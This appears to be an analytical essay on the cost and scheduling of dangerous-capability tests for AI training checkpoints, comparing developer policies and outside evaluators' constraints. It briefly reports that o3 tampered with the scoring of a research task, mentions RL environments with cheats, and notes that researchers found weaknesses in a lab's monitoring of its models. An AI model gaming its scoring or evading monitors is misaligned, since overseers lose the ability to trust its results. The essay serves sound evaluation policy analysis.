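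One-time work is harder to automate. Agents can write tasks, build sandboxes and connect tests to a platform, which helps most when a suite needs longer tasks every few months. But each new task needs checking, and Anthropic's experience with RL environments suggests that checking becomes the bottleneck. Software reviewed every environment before and during training runs, but a person had to decide on each one it flagged. As a result, by spring 2026, environments with cheats and misconfigurations were arriving faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer.

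Another problem with using models as reviewers is that the strongest one available is often closely related to the checkpoint under test and may miss the same things. An older, released model is a safer choice but may not recognise an attack beyond its own ability. The two METR and Redwood employees took three weeks to find the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and a developer would need to repeat some of that work whenever it changed either the monitor or the kind of model being monitored.

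## Where cost leads to fewer or smaller tests

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to test every checkpoint. Anthropic once committed to tests at fixed steps during training but has since dropped them. OpenAI requires tests before release, and requires earlier tests only if it expects danger. Both companies cite the time that good tests take more than the price of compute.

### What developers have committed to

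In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, and committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training (Anthropic, 2023). It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It did not plan to test more often, because evaluating a model in the middle of training takes effort, and serious tests can take a long time if the model needs fine-tuning first.

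To make a fourfold gap in effective compute between tests safe, Anthropic designed its tests to raise an alarm early. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the alarm and the level of ability that worried it. Suppose a test on day 15 of a 90-day run raises no alarm. The next test falls on day 60, after a fourfold increase. If compute is a good guide to ability, even a model that only just avoided an alarm on day 15 would not reach the dangerous level until day 90, after a sixfold increase. The developer would have 30 days to finish its tests while training continued.

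Anthropic abandoned this design in stages. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) adds that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that it wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not good enough to set a number with confidence.

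The October 2024 version also made most testing conditional on a preliminary check, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this rule. Anthropic would fully assess a model only if it was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, meaning it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged from automated tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Other models needed no further testing unless the officer responsible for the policy asked for it.

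These rules no longer apply. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July sets no testing interval based on compute. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly released models, plus any model in internal use whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those Anthropic has already reported on. If Anthropic finds that it is using such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These duties begin with use or release, so a model could finish training without being tested along the way. Anthropic may still run tests during training, but the policy no longer requires them at set points.

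A fixed calendar interval also allows more growth in effective compute between tests as progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, and a doubled pace with an 81-fold increase. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the ordinary pace and ninefold at the doubled pace. The old fourfold rule would have required a test about every seven and a half months at the ordinary pace and about every four months at the doubled pace.

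OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates quick tests from thorough ones. Every covered model takes automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, before deployment, and OpenAI chooses a warning score for each test in advance. Deep Dives gather further evidence through methods such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, and a group of company leaders decides whether a model needs one. During development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

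OpenAI attributed this split between automated tests and deeper studies to the pace of its releases. Advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it was deploying them more often and needed tests that could keep up. The deeper studies would periodically check that the automated tests were still reliable. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment.

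In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind set longer intervals between tests than Anthropic did. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google has since replaced that version.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute. They also agree to give evaluators enough staff, and enough compute for long runs and repeats. Developers choose the trigger points, so a company could comply with only a few tests per run. Anthropic (2026) says it addresses such legal requirements in a separate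 compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't contain all of its commitments.

### Which checkpoints developers test

In the system card it published with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, OpenAI reported that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final release candidates to test for autonomy, deception and hacking. One assessor, METR, tested the early checkpoints for 15 days and found that o3 tampered with the scoring of one AI research task in 5 of 24 attempts.

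Even so, testing an early checkpoint and a release candidate shows very little of how an ability develops during training. Specialists also tested how the two models handled images, using several checkpoints over the testing period, but OpenAI grouped the results together, so readers can't tell whether later checkpoints behaved differently.

The most demanding tests usually come last. The Frontier Model Forum describes an order in which developers can run them:

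- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for particular skills that experts think stand between a novice and a weapon, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation is an uplift trial that covers a long stretch of a simulated attack.

A developer can stop testing once the evidence shows that the model is safe enough, and for models behind the frontier the benchmark comparison is usually sufficient. The Forum warns that the process is less orderly in practice, and developers may run different kinds of assessment at the same time.

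METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, applies similar reasoning. It starts with low-cost benchmarks and sets thresholds well below human expert scores. A model that stays below these thresholds needs no full assessment. Once a model exceeds them, the company runs the full assessment, then repeats it at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

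In its August report, Anthropic also assesses two models that it does not plan to release, the stronger of which is for internal use only, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August report describes the company's models as of 15 July, which Mowshowitz considers quite a long time ago given how fast AI is moving.

### What each saving can miss

A developer can reduce the cost by testing fewer checkpoints, or by making each test smaller or less thorough. The table shows the estimated savings, based on the prices and hours assumed earlier for the illustrative suite.

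| Saving | Amount saved | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing 10 checkpoints instead of 1,000 | $5.1–$8.6 million per run | An ability that appears between tests |
| Running half of the hacking tasks | about $1,800 per checkpoint | A rare success on a task left out |
| Limiting hacking attempts to 2.5 million tokens | at least $2,650 per checkpoint | Attacks that take many steps |
| Skipping elicitation | $1,600 per checkpoint | Skill that a better prompt or scaffold would reveal |
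| Skipping expert grading | $2,500 per checkpoint | Dangerous answers that a program can't judge |

#### Fewer tasks

A small set of hard tasks can make a model look safer than the evidence justifies. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on four hard hacking challenges, and the model solved none of them. That result is consistent with a model that could solve up to about half of all similar challenges. Pattern Labs also looked at how o3 failed and found, for example, that it sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious one and changed its whole strategy. This analysis supported the company's conclusion that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

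A developer can also use one easier test in place of several harder ones. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This works only while models fail the easier test. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 remained below the lower threshold, but said that ruling out that threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

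A model can also improve more on a specific ability than its general scores suggest. According to Mowshowitz, the stronger internal model in Anthropic's August report was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer that used only the general index to decide when to run its research tests might have skipped them for this model.

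#### Smaller token budgets

The AISI experiments described earlier show how much hacking ability a token limit can hide. FrontierMath scores may show the same effect. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, notes that leading models scored below 2% when the test first came out, while OpenAI later reported 25% for o3. o3 also used significantly more inference compute, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the extra compute rather than a better model.

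#### Weaker elicitation

Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. OpenAI treats the results of even its best elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better methods after release.

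The table prices elicitation at two days of staff time, but doing it properly could cost far more. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if extra post-training costing less than 1% of its total training cost could give it a dangerous ability. For the illustrative pretraining run, 1% is about $1.1 million, or at least 130 times the list price of the full suite.

Suppose a developer spent 1% of the training cost so far on elicitation at each checkpoint. With 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, elicitation would cost about five times as much as the pretraining run. With four tests, each after a fourfold increase in compute, it would cost about 1.3% as much as pretraining, or $1.5 million. Anthropic did not say it spent this much on each test, and in 2024 it replaced the 1% figure with a general aim of matching the effort it expects from attackers. Still, elicitation at this level is the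 clearest case in which cost alone would rule out testing every checkpoint.

#### No expert trials

When only quick tests are practical, the results can leave the level of risk unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic said its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high.

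Anthropic therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More compute would not shorten these studies, because their length depends on how fast people can work in a laboratory.

### A few thorough tests or many small ones

Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval supports running fewer, better tests. Repeating a weak test does not correct its errors. If every attempt stops after 2.5 million tokens, even 1,000 rounds will miss an attack that needs more. The developer would learn more about the worst the model could do from one round with a large budget and careful elicitation.

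The main objection to testing less often is that abilities can rise sharply between thorough tests. Under the rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024, a model with three times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model needed no full assessment until six months had passed. At the same time, Anthropic accepted that one set of its tests was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, partly because capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale.

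Progress has looked less smooth since. Mowshowitz describes the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles. The jump shows how much can change between one tested model and the next, but because these are two different models, it does not show that an ability can appear suddenly within a single training run.

Many developers could combine the two approaches, as in the tiered schedule described earlier, by using small tests to decide when to run a thorough one. This requires a small test whose score rises as the model becomes more dangerous. Coefficient Giving lists how reliably simple measures can predict complex abilities as an open question, and hopes that research on it could show when to run the resource-intensive tests.

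Using a small test to choose which checkpoints need a closer look also fails when every new model passes it, as with Anthropic's quick biology tests. The developer can then write harder quick tests, or assume that the model has the ability and apply safeguards to match. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards when it could not show that a model was below a threshold. Assuming the ability saves some testing, but the developer has to pay for safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary.

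### What outside evaluators run into

Outside evaluators have much less control over their tests than developers do. In July 2026 Axios reported that they get days instead of weeks with a model, often through a single connection shared with other testers. The connection has a usage limit, so they cannot run large evaluations in that time. The evaluators also reported that tests of hacking skill were becoming prohibitively expensive as larger tests used more compute.

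A usage limit can matter more than the price of the tokens. With a limit of a million tokens a minute, the 355 hacking attempts in the illustrative suite, at 10 million tokens each, would take one group about two and a half days. If five groups each ran them and shared the limit equally, they would take about 12 days. If the limit did not count text the model had already read, all five groups could finish in about 15 hours. The compute would cost each group the same in every case.

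Building harder tests is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal's team would have to buy information about these vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with buyers such as the Russian and North Korean governments. One vulnerability would cost as much as 5,000 to 10,000 attempts at AISI's average price.

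Canal also said that one leading AI company had dismissed the concern, saying its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet. Doing so would save the evaluator money but expose real systems to attack, a harm that sandboxes are meant to prevent.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from companies choosing whether to let outsiders test their models, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Coefficient Giving also names access as a major constraint and expects access to get worse as companies tighten security around their models.

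### Whether cost is the real limit

Whether cost limits testing depends on the type of cost and who bears it. Evaluators told Axios that compute was a problem. The Frontier Model Forum says that resource constraints, a model's expected abilities and the plans for its release all influence how developers test it, but doesn't specify which resources. Anthropic says it spaces out its tests for reasons of effort, time and quality, and OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because of the speed of its releases. The claim that developers test fewer checkpoints because of the price of compute is an inference.

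The earlier estimates suggest that a rich laboratory could afford much more testing. Running the full suite on 1,000 checkpoints would cost about 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. Skilled staff are scarcer. A safety team could also run short of compute at a company that has plenty, since safety work received only about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident suggests that priorities matter too. Before the incident, the company focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run that used tools. Within weeks, it adopted the wider monitoring described earlier, despite the overhead, and paused some of its training. OpenAI probably did not gain much compute or staff in those weeks, but it had become more worried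 about the risk. However, this example concerns monitoring, and a company might not make the same choice about capability tests.

Developers also have a financial reason not to test too early. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached Critical, the highest danger level in its framework, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On the illustrative run, one idle day would cost about $1.24 million, compared with at most $8,700 for the test that led to the halt. I know of no evidence that a company has avoided a test for this reason. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and it tightened its controls as a result.

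Access is the easiest constraint for a rich company to change. Raising a usage limit or giving evaluators two more weeks with a model requires little extra compute, although it could delay a release and increase the risk that somebody steals the weights. Letting outsiders test during training, as Apollo proposes, would avoid most of the delay but require the company to share unfinished models.

Falling prices provide a rough check on the compute explanation. The input price of Anthropic's Opus models has fallen by nearly three-quarters since 2025. If token prices were the main limit, developers should be promising more frequent tests, but Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six and then dropped its compute-based interval altogether. The comparison is imperfect because the tests are also growing. By AISI's figures, the longest hacking tasks need more tokens each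 year, enough to offset a price cut of that size.
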